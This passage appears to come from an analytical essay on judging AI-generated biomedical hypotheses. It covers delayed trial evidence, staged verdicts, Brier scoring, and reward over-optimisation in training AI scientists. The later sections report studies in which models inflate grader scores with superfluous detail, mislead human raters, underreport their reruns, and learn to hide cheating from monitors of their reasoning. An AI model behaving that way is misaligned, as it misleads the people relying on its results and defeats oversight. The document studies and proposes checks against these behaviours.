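In November 2025 the US government began removing dementia from the boxed warning on menopausal hormone therapy labels. HHS's *FDA Initiates Removal of Black Box Warnings from Menopausal Hormone Replacement Therapy* also cited a 35% lower risk of Alzheimer's among the benefits associated with the therapy. A month later, a review in a Lancet journal, *Menopause hormone therapy and risk of mild cognitive impairment or dementia* (2025), pooled one trial and nine observational studies with just over a million participants. It found no significant increase or decrease in risk, whatever the type, timing or duration of treatment.

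Similarly, the World Health Organization's *Risk reduction of cognitive decline and dementia* (2026) recommends against using hormones to prevent dementia in women aged 65 and over, and makes no recommendation for younger women because the evidence is insufficient.

Then two favourable studies appeared in August 2026. Park (2026) reports in *Estrogen Therapy May Help Protect Against Alzheimer's Disease, Study Says* that women in an autopsy study who had taken oestrogen alone had 35% lower odds of having the brain changes typical of Alzheimer's. They also had 39% lower odds of a dementia diagnosis during their lives, according to Stanford University (2026). An autopsy is a more objective measure than a doctor's diagnosis, but it doesn't address the older problem that women who take hormones differ from women who don't. Hadi Hosseini, one of the researchers, told Park that the results do not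 establish cause and effect.

Accounts of this study also differ on when the women started taking oestrogen. Park writes that they received it at menopause, although she adds that the study did not detail when they began. The American Academy of Neurology, whose journal published the study, states that users started after the age of 70 on average. If the Academy is right, the study supports a benefit at an age when the critical window should have closed.

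The other study used UK Biobank, a long-running health survey. Squires, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Hormone replacement therapy and dementia risk among postmenopausal women*, followed 183,450 women for an average of 13 years and recorded 3,948 cases of dementia. Women who had used hormones for at least a year had a hazard ratio of 0.90 for dementia. The ratio was 0.74 for women whose menopause followed surgery and 0.94 for women with a natural menopause, though the confidence interval for the second group just included no effect. Among starting ages, 51 to 56 was associated with the lowest risk, with a hazard ratio of 0.77.

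Surgery on the ovaries can remove most of a woman's oestrogen at once, so a larger benefit in that group is biologically plausible and perhaps the most promising lead in this evidence. But Squires and colleagues used the same kind of study that made oestrogen look protective in the 1990s. They did not know which hormones the women took, and they could adjust only for the differences between women that the survey had measured.

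### The score depends on the year

An evaluator who repeatedly judged the claim "taking oestrogen lowers a woman's risk of dementia" would have given a different answer almost every time.

| Scored at the end of | Most recent important evidence | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Observational studies, mostly favourable | Promising, but no trial |
| 2003 | Hazard ratio 2.05 on combined therapy | Refuted for combined therapy started at 65 or later |
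| 2004 | Hazard ratio 1.49 on oestrogen alone, not significant | Oestrogen alone unresolved, probably no benefit |
| 2017 | Hazard ratio 0.74 for dementia deaths on oestrogen alone | Oestrogen alone unresolved, possibly a benefit |
| 2026 | Two favourable observational studies and a neutral review | Oestrogen alone unresolved; no adequate trial of starting at menopause |

Much of this movement occurs because the claim doesn't specify the hormone, the woman's age or the outcome. The verdicts would look far more stable if it were split into three claims. The first, about combined therapy after 65, has been judged false since 2003. The second, about starting at menopause, has never been properly tested. The disputes are mostly about the third, which concerns oestrogen alone in older women.

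A whole system's score also depends on the year and standard the evaluator chooses. In 1997, an evaluator who accepted any supporting study in people could have counted all four of Swanson and Smalheiser's predictions described here as confirmed. One who required a large trial of the exact claim could have confirmed none of them, then or now. Four predictions are too few for a useful hit rate, but the choice of standard could just as easily move the score from 100% to zero with 400.

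### Rules for keeping the record

#### Staged verdicts

A dated verdict at every stage of testing is better than a single "true" or "false", which leaves out most of what researchers have learned. The entry for fish oil in primary Raynaud's might read as follows.

| Stage | Verdict in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | Supported | Platelets clump less on a diet rich in EPA |
| Small trial, cold tolerance | Weakly supported | 1989 trial, with 20 patients in the main comparison |
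| Small trial, attacks at home | Untested | No figures in the trial's abstract |
| Large trial | Untested | None known |

A reader can then see that the claim has passed every test so far, but that the decisive test has not been run. The stages also let evaluators compare systems early. For example, they can compare two generators on blood test results after a year, as long as nobody presents that as a comparison of cures.

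#### Fixed dates and separate categories

The evaluator should set the scoring dates when recording the claims, for example after 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, and score the whole batch each time. Otherwise a developer can announce the results in whichever year looks best, as a supporter of oestrogen could have done in 2001. The evaluator should add new verdicts beside the old ones, with the evidence for each change. If a trial's main outcome is switched, as it was in the memory study, the record should have one verdict for the original wording and another for what the trial measured.

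Every claim belongs in one of four categories: confirmed, refuted, tested but unresolved, or untested. "Untested" has to include claims whose trials stopped for lack of money or patients, because those failures are not evidence about the drug. A claim tested only in a small trial with no significant result, such as the trial comparing indomethacin with placebo in 51 patients, is usually unresolved.

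#### Claims that are still open

Recent claims have had less time to be confirmed, so a system that has just produced a large batch will look worse than it is. Suppose a system recorded 50 claims in 2016 and 150 in 2022. By 2026, laboratories have confirmed 10 of the 50 older claims and 3 of the 150 newer ones. The apparent success rate is 13 out of 200, or 6.5%.

Researchers who study survival after cancer have the same problem with patients who joined a study late, and their method works here. All 200 claims have had at least four years. If 2 of the older claims were confirmed within their first four years, then 5 of 200, or 2.5%, succeeded in that time. Only the older batch shows what happens next. Of its 48 claims that were still open after four years, 8 succeeded by year ten, or 16.7%. The estimated share confirmed within ten years is therefore

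1 − (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.167) ≈ 19%,

three times the naive figure. The method uses the recent claims instead of discarding them, but it assumes that they will fare like the older ones after year four. This may well be wrong if a newer model produced them. The example also leaves out refutations. A refuted claim can no longer succeed, so the calculation has to keep it in the total as a failure instead of treating it as still open.

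#### Scoring the probabilities

For claims that came with probabilities, the average Brier score is

B = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of settled claims, and pᵢ and oᵢ are the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0) of claim i. Suppose a system gave four claims probabilities of 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and only the 60% claim was confirmed. Its score is

(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.075.

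Someone who gave every claim 25% would have scored 0.1875, so the system's forecasts contained real information about which claim would succeed.

The comparison is necessary because the raw score can look excellent when true claims are rare. If 2% of claims are true, a forecaster who always answers 2% will score about 0.02 without knowing anything about the individual claims. The evaluator should report the improvement over always answering with the share of claims that are true. In the example with four claims, that improvement is 1 − 0.075/0.1875, or 60%.

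Forecasts also need dates. A model that gave oestrogen 70% in 2001 and 10% in 2003 had not predicted the trial's result, so the two forecasts need separate scores. An average over settled claims can mislead while many others are still open, because the claims that settle early are often those that are cheap and easy to test. One remedy is to give each open claim a provisional score, which is the Brier score expected if independent experts' current estimate is right. For fish oil, a 20% forecast and a current estimate of 30% give a provisional score of 0.22. The evaluator should label such scores clearly and replace them when the claims are settled.

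Whoever keeps the record should store every early score beside the claim, including expert ratings, model forecasts and laboratory results. By the time most of the claims are settled, the system that proposed them will be obsolete, and few people will care about its hit rate. The correlation between each kind of early score and the final verdicts will be much more useful, because it measures predictive validity directly. With 100 settled claims, the margin of error on such a correlation is about 0.2 either way. Scannell and Bosley found that a difference of just 0.1 could outweigh a tenfold increase in the number of candidates, so laboratories and funders would have to pool their records to measure the correlation well.

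## Selecting and training AI scientists on early scores

The correlation between an early score and the final verdict can change once people act on the score. A funder who tests only the top-rated hypotheses should expect them to be worse than their ratings. A developer who trains a model to earn high ratings may find that the ratings no longer help predict which hypotheses are true.

### The best score is partly luck

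Suppose a system proposes 1,000 hypotheses. Each has a true quality t, which nobody can observe yet, and an early score s = t + e, where e is the scoring error. Suppose also that t and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal values averages about 3.24, so the top score averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Because t and e have the same variance, each accounts for half of the top score on average, and the top-scoring hypothesis has an average true quality of only about 2.3.

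Picking by score was still better than picking at random, which would give an average quality of 0. But it would be a mistake to take the winner's score of 4.6 as its true quality. If the error has standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the true quality of a hypothesis with score s is s / (1 + σ²), which gives the following results for the winner.

| Standard deviation of the error | Average top score | Average true quality of the winner |
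|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |

The noisiest score gives its winner the highest rating, but that winner is the worst of the selected hypotheses. A developer's highest-scoring example is therefore weak evidence of how good its system is. In the second row, new ratings from someone who took no part in the selection would average 2.3, so re-rating the winners is an easy way to measure how much selection inflated their scores.

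Real selection can be stricter than one in 1,000. According to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours in one Anthropic project. A laboratory tested 211 of them, about one in 1,500, and 17 met the preset standard for binding.

The calculation above also overstates how well the score works, because it treats every error as independent noise. Suppose instead that 1% of hypotheses have a feature, such as a fashionable gene, that adds 6 points to the score without improving true quality. Among 1,000 hypotheses, about ten will have the feature, and the highest-scoring hypothesis will almost always be one of them. On average, it will score about 8.2 and have a true quality of 1.1, the same true quality the funder would get by choosing the highest-scoring of ten hypotheses instead of 1,000.

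Some systems also rewrite hypotheses to raise their scores. In *BioDisco*, a critic agent scores each hypothesis out of 20, and other agents revise it in response, for up to three rounds. The system discards hypotheses that keep scoring badly and returns the highest-scoring ones with their scores. Revision can correct faults, but it can also add features that raise the score without improving the hypothesis, so a final score of 17 out of 20 is weaker evidence of quality than the same score on a first draft.

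### Why training is worse than picking

Selection can only choose among existing hypotheses, but *reinforcement learning* changes which hypotheses a model produces. The model produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If fashionable genes raise the score, a model that used them in 1% of its hypotheses may come to use them in nearly all. Whenever it replaces a correct but unfashionable gene with a fashionable one, the score rises and the hypothesis becomes less accurate. A correlation between score and accuracy measured before training therefore can't be relied on for the trained model's hypotheses.

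Experiments on language models have shown this. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two summaries people will prefer, and then trained another model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. People liked the summaries more at first, but liked them less as training continued, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

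Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised against a small model, the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the large model's score roughly followed

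d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection had moved from the original model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Picking can therefore do harm too, if someone picks hard enough from a large enough pool. Bigger reward models raised the peak, but a developer without the large model would not have known when to stop. For biomedical hypotheses, the equivalent of the large model is the ground truth, which arrives years after training ends.

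### Rewards from citations, experts and rubrics

Citation counts are one substitute for knowing whether a hypothesis is true. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained models to pick the more cited paper from titles and abstracts. The best model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training period, so it had learned something general about what gets cited.

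They then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model that proposes ideas. The ideas in each batch competed in a tournament, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. The trained model's ideas beat the original model's 81.5% of the time, according to a panel of three other language models.

The citation data added only 8.5 points to this win rate. A model trained with an ordinary judge, which had never learned about citations, won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement came from learning to produce ideas that a language model rates highly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas experimentally. Even a perfect predictor of citations could favor false claims in medicine, where a claim can collect citations for a decade before a large trial refutes it.

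Editors' decisions are another substitute for long-term results. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on years of publication records in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*. Their best model reached 59% accuracy, compared with 42% for panels of journal editors and board members. Such a model could help an editor sort submissions, but it also learns to reproduce whatever mistakes journals make.

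Experts' preferences are harder to learn, partly because experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, chosen partly because the researchers felt strongly about them, estimated human agreement was 77% and Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points, so the model may have done no better than chance.

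*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest recent example of over-optimisation in research planning. A model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten requirements that a good plan should meet. Another model learned to write plans for these goals without seeing the requirements. A copy of this model, frozen before training, was given the requirements and graded each plan. The reward was the share of requirements that the grader judged the plan to have met.

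The grader's scores rose throughout training. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, also graded the plans. It had helped select the training examples, but its grades did not count toward the reward. Those grades began to diverge from the grader's after about step 120. Later plans contained superfluous details, which Goel and colleagues suspect were inflating the grader's scores, so they used the version of the trained model from step 100.

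Machine-learning experts compared that version's plans with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and expected better outcomes from them in 73%, but found them more feasible in only 36%. Nobody carried out the plans, and experts have a poor record of predicting which proposals will work. For medical research goals, only language models judged the plans.

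The grading also seems to favour detail over proven methods. In one comparison, a small trained model met 29.7% of the requirements, while summaries of the papers' own solutions met 24.1%. Goel and colleagues attribute the lower score to vague summaries, which is plausible, but then a detailed account of an untried method can outscore a vague account of one that worked.

### Rewards from experiments

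Past results are closer to the truth than opinions. *DeepImagine* (2026) trains models to predict clinical trial results by having them predict how a known trial's outcome would change if one factor, such as the drug, were different. Its models did better than ones trained to predict outcomes directly. It draws on 14,451 recent Phase II and III trials, of which 50.45% missed their main objectives. This balance helps because a model trained only on successes would learn to predict success. But someone had already chosen to pay for a trial of every one of these hypotheses, so they are poor training data for judging a generator's unfiltered output.

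Cell experiments supply far more data. *PertMind* (2026) rewards a model for predicting how genes respond when researchers disturb a cell, and adds a reward for getting intermediate biological pathways right. The pathway reward is based on gene activity, which the paper notes doesn't directly measure what the proteins are doing, so a model could learn the pattern in gene activity and still be wrong about the mechanism. As a sensible precaution, the model isn't told which of its predictions will count, so it can't concentrate on those.

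In AI research, it is feasible to run every proposed experiment, which avoids the need for a substitute score. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to two programs that train language models. Computers ran every proposal, and the measured result became the reward.

On one task, training a model to solve mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. Both averages are below the unmodified program's 48.0% because proposals that failed to run counted as zero. The best result in each round showed no clear improvement. On the other task, the model increasingly made safe proposals that nearly always ran. In the first round, 51 of 128 proposals used one of two simple ideas, and by the end 119 did.

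The score was accurate here, so the models were not fooling the judge. Training rewarded a good average, but a laboratory usually wants one excellent hypothesis. A search that showed models the earlier results, without retraining them, did much better, reaching 69.4% accuracy on the mathematics task.

*REI* (2026) found a similar narrowing. Training improved a model's proposals on the task it was trained on but not on others, and concentrated them in a few families of methods. The wording stayed varied, so measuring diversity by vocabulary would not have revealed the change. The best result can still improve, however. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a small trained model beat a much stronger untrained one, scoring 63.1 for the best of three attempts. Its training shifted proposals toward types that worked more often, such as better data preparation.

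Because real runs are expensive, *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) rewards each proposed experiment according to the gain a model predicts from records of real experiments. The reward is again an early score that the system being trained can exploit. The designers had to rank repeated proposals below all valid ones, since a repeat could have a high predicted gain but add no new knowledge.

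Biological laboratories have produced less evidence. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) studied CRISPR screens, in which researchers switch genes off to see which ones affect a cell. Every language model tested found fewer of the important genes when it could not see earlier results, so models do use laboratory feedback. A system trained to adapt to such feedback did better still. Lila, a company that runs automated laboratories, advertises real experiments as a source of training rewards but gives no results.

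### Learning where answers come quickly

A developer could train a model on problems whose answers come within hours and hope that the skill carries over to problems that take years. Whether this works depends on the skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one candidate, the ability to choose AI experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

The benchmark has eight tasks, in areas such as selecting training data. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of GPU time. Human experts worked under the same rules, and the best human score on each task is the baseline. A model that reaches that score with half the compute has a multiplier of 2.

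Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. Models are mainly getting quicker at reaching good answers, which would be valuable in biology, where each experiment costs far more.

But Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to check, with scoring that typically takes under ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method and the scores on four tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0, an older model, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, but they suggest that a good part of the skill depends on having a clear score to aim at, which someone looking for a Raynaud's treatment doesn't have.

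Another concern is how the models handle chance results. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This habit might do little harm when a rerun takes an hour, but it could waste years of work when the experiment relies on an unreliable cell assay.

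Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so the result is as much evidence about the tasks as about the models.

Direct evidence of transfer is mixed. *REI* found no evidence of transfer between tasks. Goel and colleagues found that training on medical goals improved plans for machine-learning research by 15%, but language models graded the plans. *TASTE* casts doubt on transfer by arguing that models would probably be much stronger already if training on one hard-to-check task helped greatly with others. A proper test would be to train a model on a task with quick results, such as protein binding, then have it predict the results of finished but unpublished animal studies.

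### Rewarding honest probabilities

A developer can also reward a model for accurately estimating how likely its answer is to be right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tells a forecasting model that it will receive −(1 − p)² if its answer is correct and −1 − p² if it is wrong, where p is its stated probability. This reward is the negative of the Brier score, with a further one-point penalty for a wrong answer. Because the penalty doesn't depend on p, the model's expected reward is still highest when it states its actual estimate. Without the penalty, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and a probability of zero.

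This rule creates another problem for a hypothesis generator, because it rewards safe hypotheses more than bold ones. If a hypothesis has a chance q of being true, an honest model's expected reward is q² − 1, which is −0.96 for a bold hypothesis with a 20% chance of being true and −0.02 for a safe one with a 99% chance. The model would learn to propose safe hypotheses, such as that EPA changes at least one property of the blood. It would be better to have one system propose the hypotheses and use an ordinary Brier score to reward another system only for the probabilities it assigns to that fixed list. Either way, the developer still needs to know which hypotheses were true.

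*Reciprocal scoring* is meant to work without the answer by paying forecasters to predict what another group of skilled forecasters will say, on the theory that each group's best guess about the other is the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against the outcome, or no scoring. Those under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those with no scoring, and slightly but not significantly less accurate than those scored on the outcome. They also spent as much time on the questions. However, they were predicting the answers of a separate panel of proven forecasters, which is easier to justify than having two groups predict each other.

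The method fails when both groups share a mistake. Suppose a cancer researcher thinks an experiment has a 20% chance of replicating but expects the other group to say 75%, the average answer of the experts in the replication study. With a squared penalty, the researcher would expect to lose 0.55² ≈ 0.30 by answering 20% and nothing by answering 75%. A researcher who answered honestly and was closest to the truth would therefore be paid least.

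Language models make this problem worse because their errors are strongly correlated. Two copies of one model could earn full marks by always answering 50%, or by giving 90% to anything that mentions a famous gene. Mixing in questions that will soon have answers, without telling the models which ones they are, would penalize such shortcuts, but only those that also fail on these questions.

### Late rewards and random tests

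The most direct remedy is to reward the model once the true result is known. Zitnik and colleagues argue that AI scientists need to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback, but current training methods need a lot of feedback. The mathematics task in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* used 10,240 experiments (256 proposals in each of 40 rounds) to raise one average by nine points. That is about 70% of the number of trials in the whole *DeepImagine* collection. Several generations of models would be replaced before results from that many new trials were available. Late results can still help to train a successor, and a funder can withhold part of a developer's payment until they arrive.

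Random laboratory tests are more practical. Suppose a model's early scores imply that 40% of its 1,000 proposals would pass a platelet test. A laboratory tests 50 at random and 10 pass, so the real rate is probably between 11% and 33%, and the scores are too high. If further training raises the predicted rate to 70% but about 20% of randomly chosen proposals still pass, training should stop. Testing only the highest-scoring proposals would show the problem less clearly, because choosing them favours proposals whose scores are too high by luck, even without over-optimisation.

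Random tests can also change incentives. If a developer gains g from each exaggerated claim that escapes testing and loses L from each one that a test exposes, honesty pays when

aL > (1 − a)g,

where a is the share of claims tested. At 5%, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain. A small company may be unable to pay that much. In training, a large penalty is only a number, but 19 proposals in 20 would provide no information, so learning would be slow and erratic.

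*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of ways to get honest reports from people about each other, notes that the possibility of an audit can discourage lying, though random error makes manipulation harder to detect. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that trying to reduce testing by also rewarding raters who agree with each other can backfire. Under fairly natural conditions, schemes that combine random checks with rewards for agreement need at least as many checks as schemes that ignore agreement. These results concern people who respond to payment, so they may not carry over exactly to trained models, but they still suggest spending spare money on more tests rather than on rewards for agreement.

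A random test keeps claims accurate only about what it measures. EPA would pass a platelet test whether or not it helped anyone with Raynaud's. A model rewarded for the platelet result would learn to find drugs that affect platelets, and some of those would be useless or dangerous in patients.

Developers can also keep some raters' scores out of the reward, as Goel and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4. This takes little effort and clearly worked for them. But Claude Sonnet 4 had also picked the training examples, and they used its scores to decide when to stop training and which methods to keep. Each such choice tunes the system slightly to that rater. A final evaluation needs raters that had no part in building the system and are of a different kind from the grader. Goel and colleagues' panel of models agreed with their human experts at only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is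 perfect.

### Persuasion when nobody can check

Delayed results make AI scientists harder to oversee. If a claim will go unchecked for ten years, a model is rewarded now for making it sound convincing, and the developer will have retired the model before the result arrives. Training that rewards approval and never penalises false hypotheses will favour persuasive writing, even if the model does no planning.

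A false hypothesis can come from honest error, learned persuasion or deliberate deception, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Example with fish oil | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The model overestimates how much thinner blood would help | Laboratory tests, or questions with known answers |
| Learned persuasion | The model has learned that a detailed mechanism wins approval, so it always supplies one | Raters' approval of false hypotheses before and after training |
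| Deliberate deception | The model's notes conclude that the dose is too low to work, but its proposal calls it effective | Comparison of the notes with the proposal, and of answers when testing is near or far off |

Honest error is by far the best documented. The wrong predictions in the yeast experiments at Chalmers, for example, need no other explanation.

There is good experimental evidence that models can learn to persuade people of wrong answers, though not for scientific hypotheses. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), trained models on human approval and had people judge their answers under time limits. The models became no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming problems. The researchers could measure this because they knew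 the right answers. The superfluous details in Goel and colleagues' later plans may be a mild form of the same effect.

Deliberate deception is harder to establish, since it requires evidence that the model had the correct information and misreported it. The Epoch AI study came close to finding such evidence, because Fable 5 described its reruns as fishing for better results but barely mentioned them in its write-up. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, reports that a model that cheated on programming tasks often stated its plan in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised it for such statements, it learned to cheat without making them. Audits of working notes are therefore most useful if developers do not train on what the auditors find there.

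No published study seems to have caught a model promoting a biomedical hypothesis it had judged false, because nobody would check for years, but nobody seems to have looked carefully. An evaluator could take 400 claims from finished but unpublished studies and tell the model that a laboratory will test half of them next week and the other half no earlier than 2045. If the model's stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' averages is about 5 points. It would be a bad sign if the model were more confident about the claims with the later test date. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the model may recognise the set-up as a test.

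### Can science correct itself as usual?

One could reply that scientists have always worked with hypotheses that take years to test. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012. Researchers have long competed for grants and citations, which are also early scores, and some have exaggerated. Rivals, replications and large trials exposed many errors, including the belief that combined hormone therapy started after 65 would prevent dementia. On this view, AI adds more hypotheses to a process that can already handle bad ones.

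The reply is partly right, because having more ideas to choose from should lead to better experiments even when the early score is mediocre. Suppose a field can test 50 hypotheses a year and picks those with the highest early scores, with true quality and scoring error each standard normal, as before. If it has 100 hypotheses to choose from, the 50 it tests will have an average true quality of 0.56. If AI raises the supply to 10,000, that average will rise to about 2.0.

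The benefit disappears if 1% of hypotheses have the feature that adds 6 points to the score. Among 10,000 hypotheses, about 100 have it, and nearly all 50 tests will go to them. Their average true quality is 0.56, the same as before the field generated 100 times as many ideas. Training on the score would make the feature even more common.

The 50 winners would score about 7 on average, so their true quality should average about 3.5, but tests would show that it was far lower. If these were platelet tests, scientists would discover the problem within weeks and could correct the score. If they were ten-year trials, the field would have started another 500 trials by the time it found out, most of them chosen for the same worthless feature.

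Human science also has some protections that AI may weaken. A scientist who oversells a hypothesis may still be in the field to answer for it when the trial results come out, and different laboratories tend to have different blind spots. If thousands of laboratories use the same few models, they will make many of the same mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human review long before the content becomes too difficult for experts to understand. In biomedicine, rivals can correct a claim only if someone has the time to read it and the money to test it.
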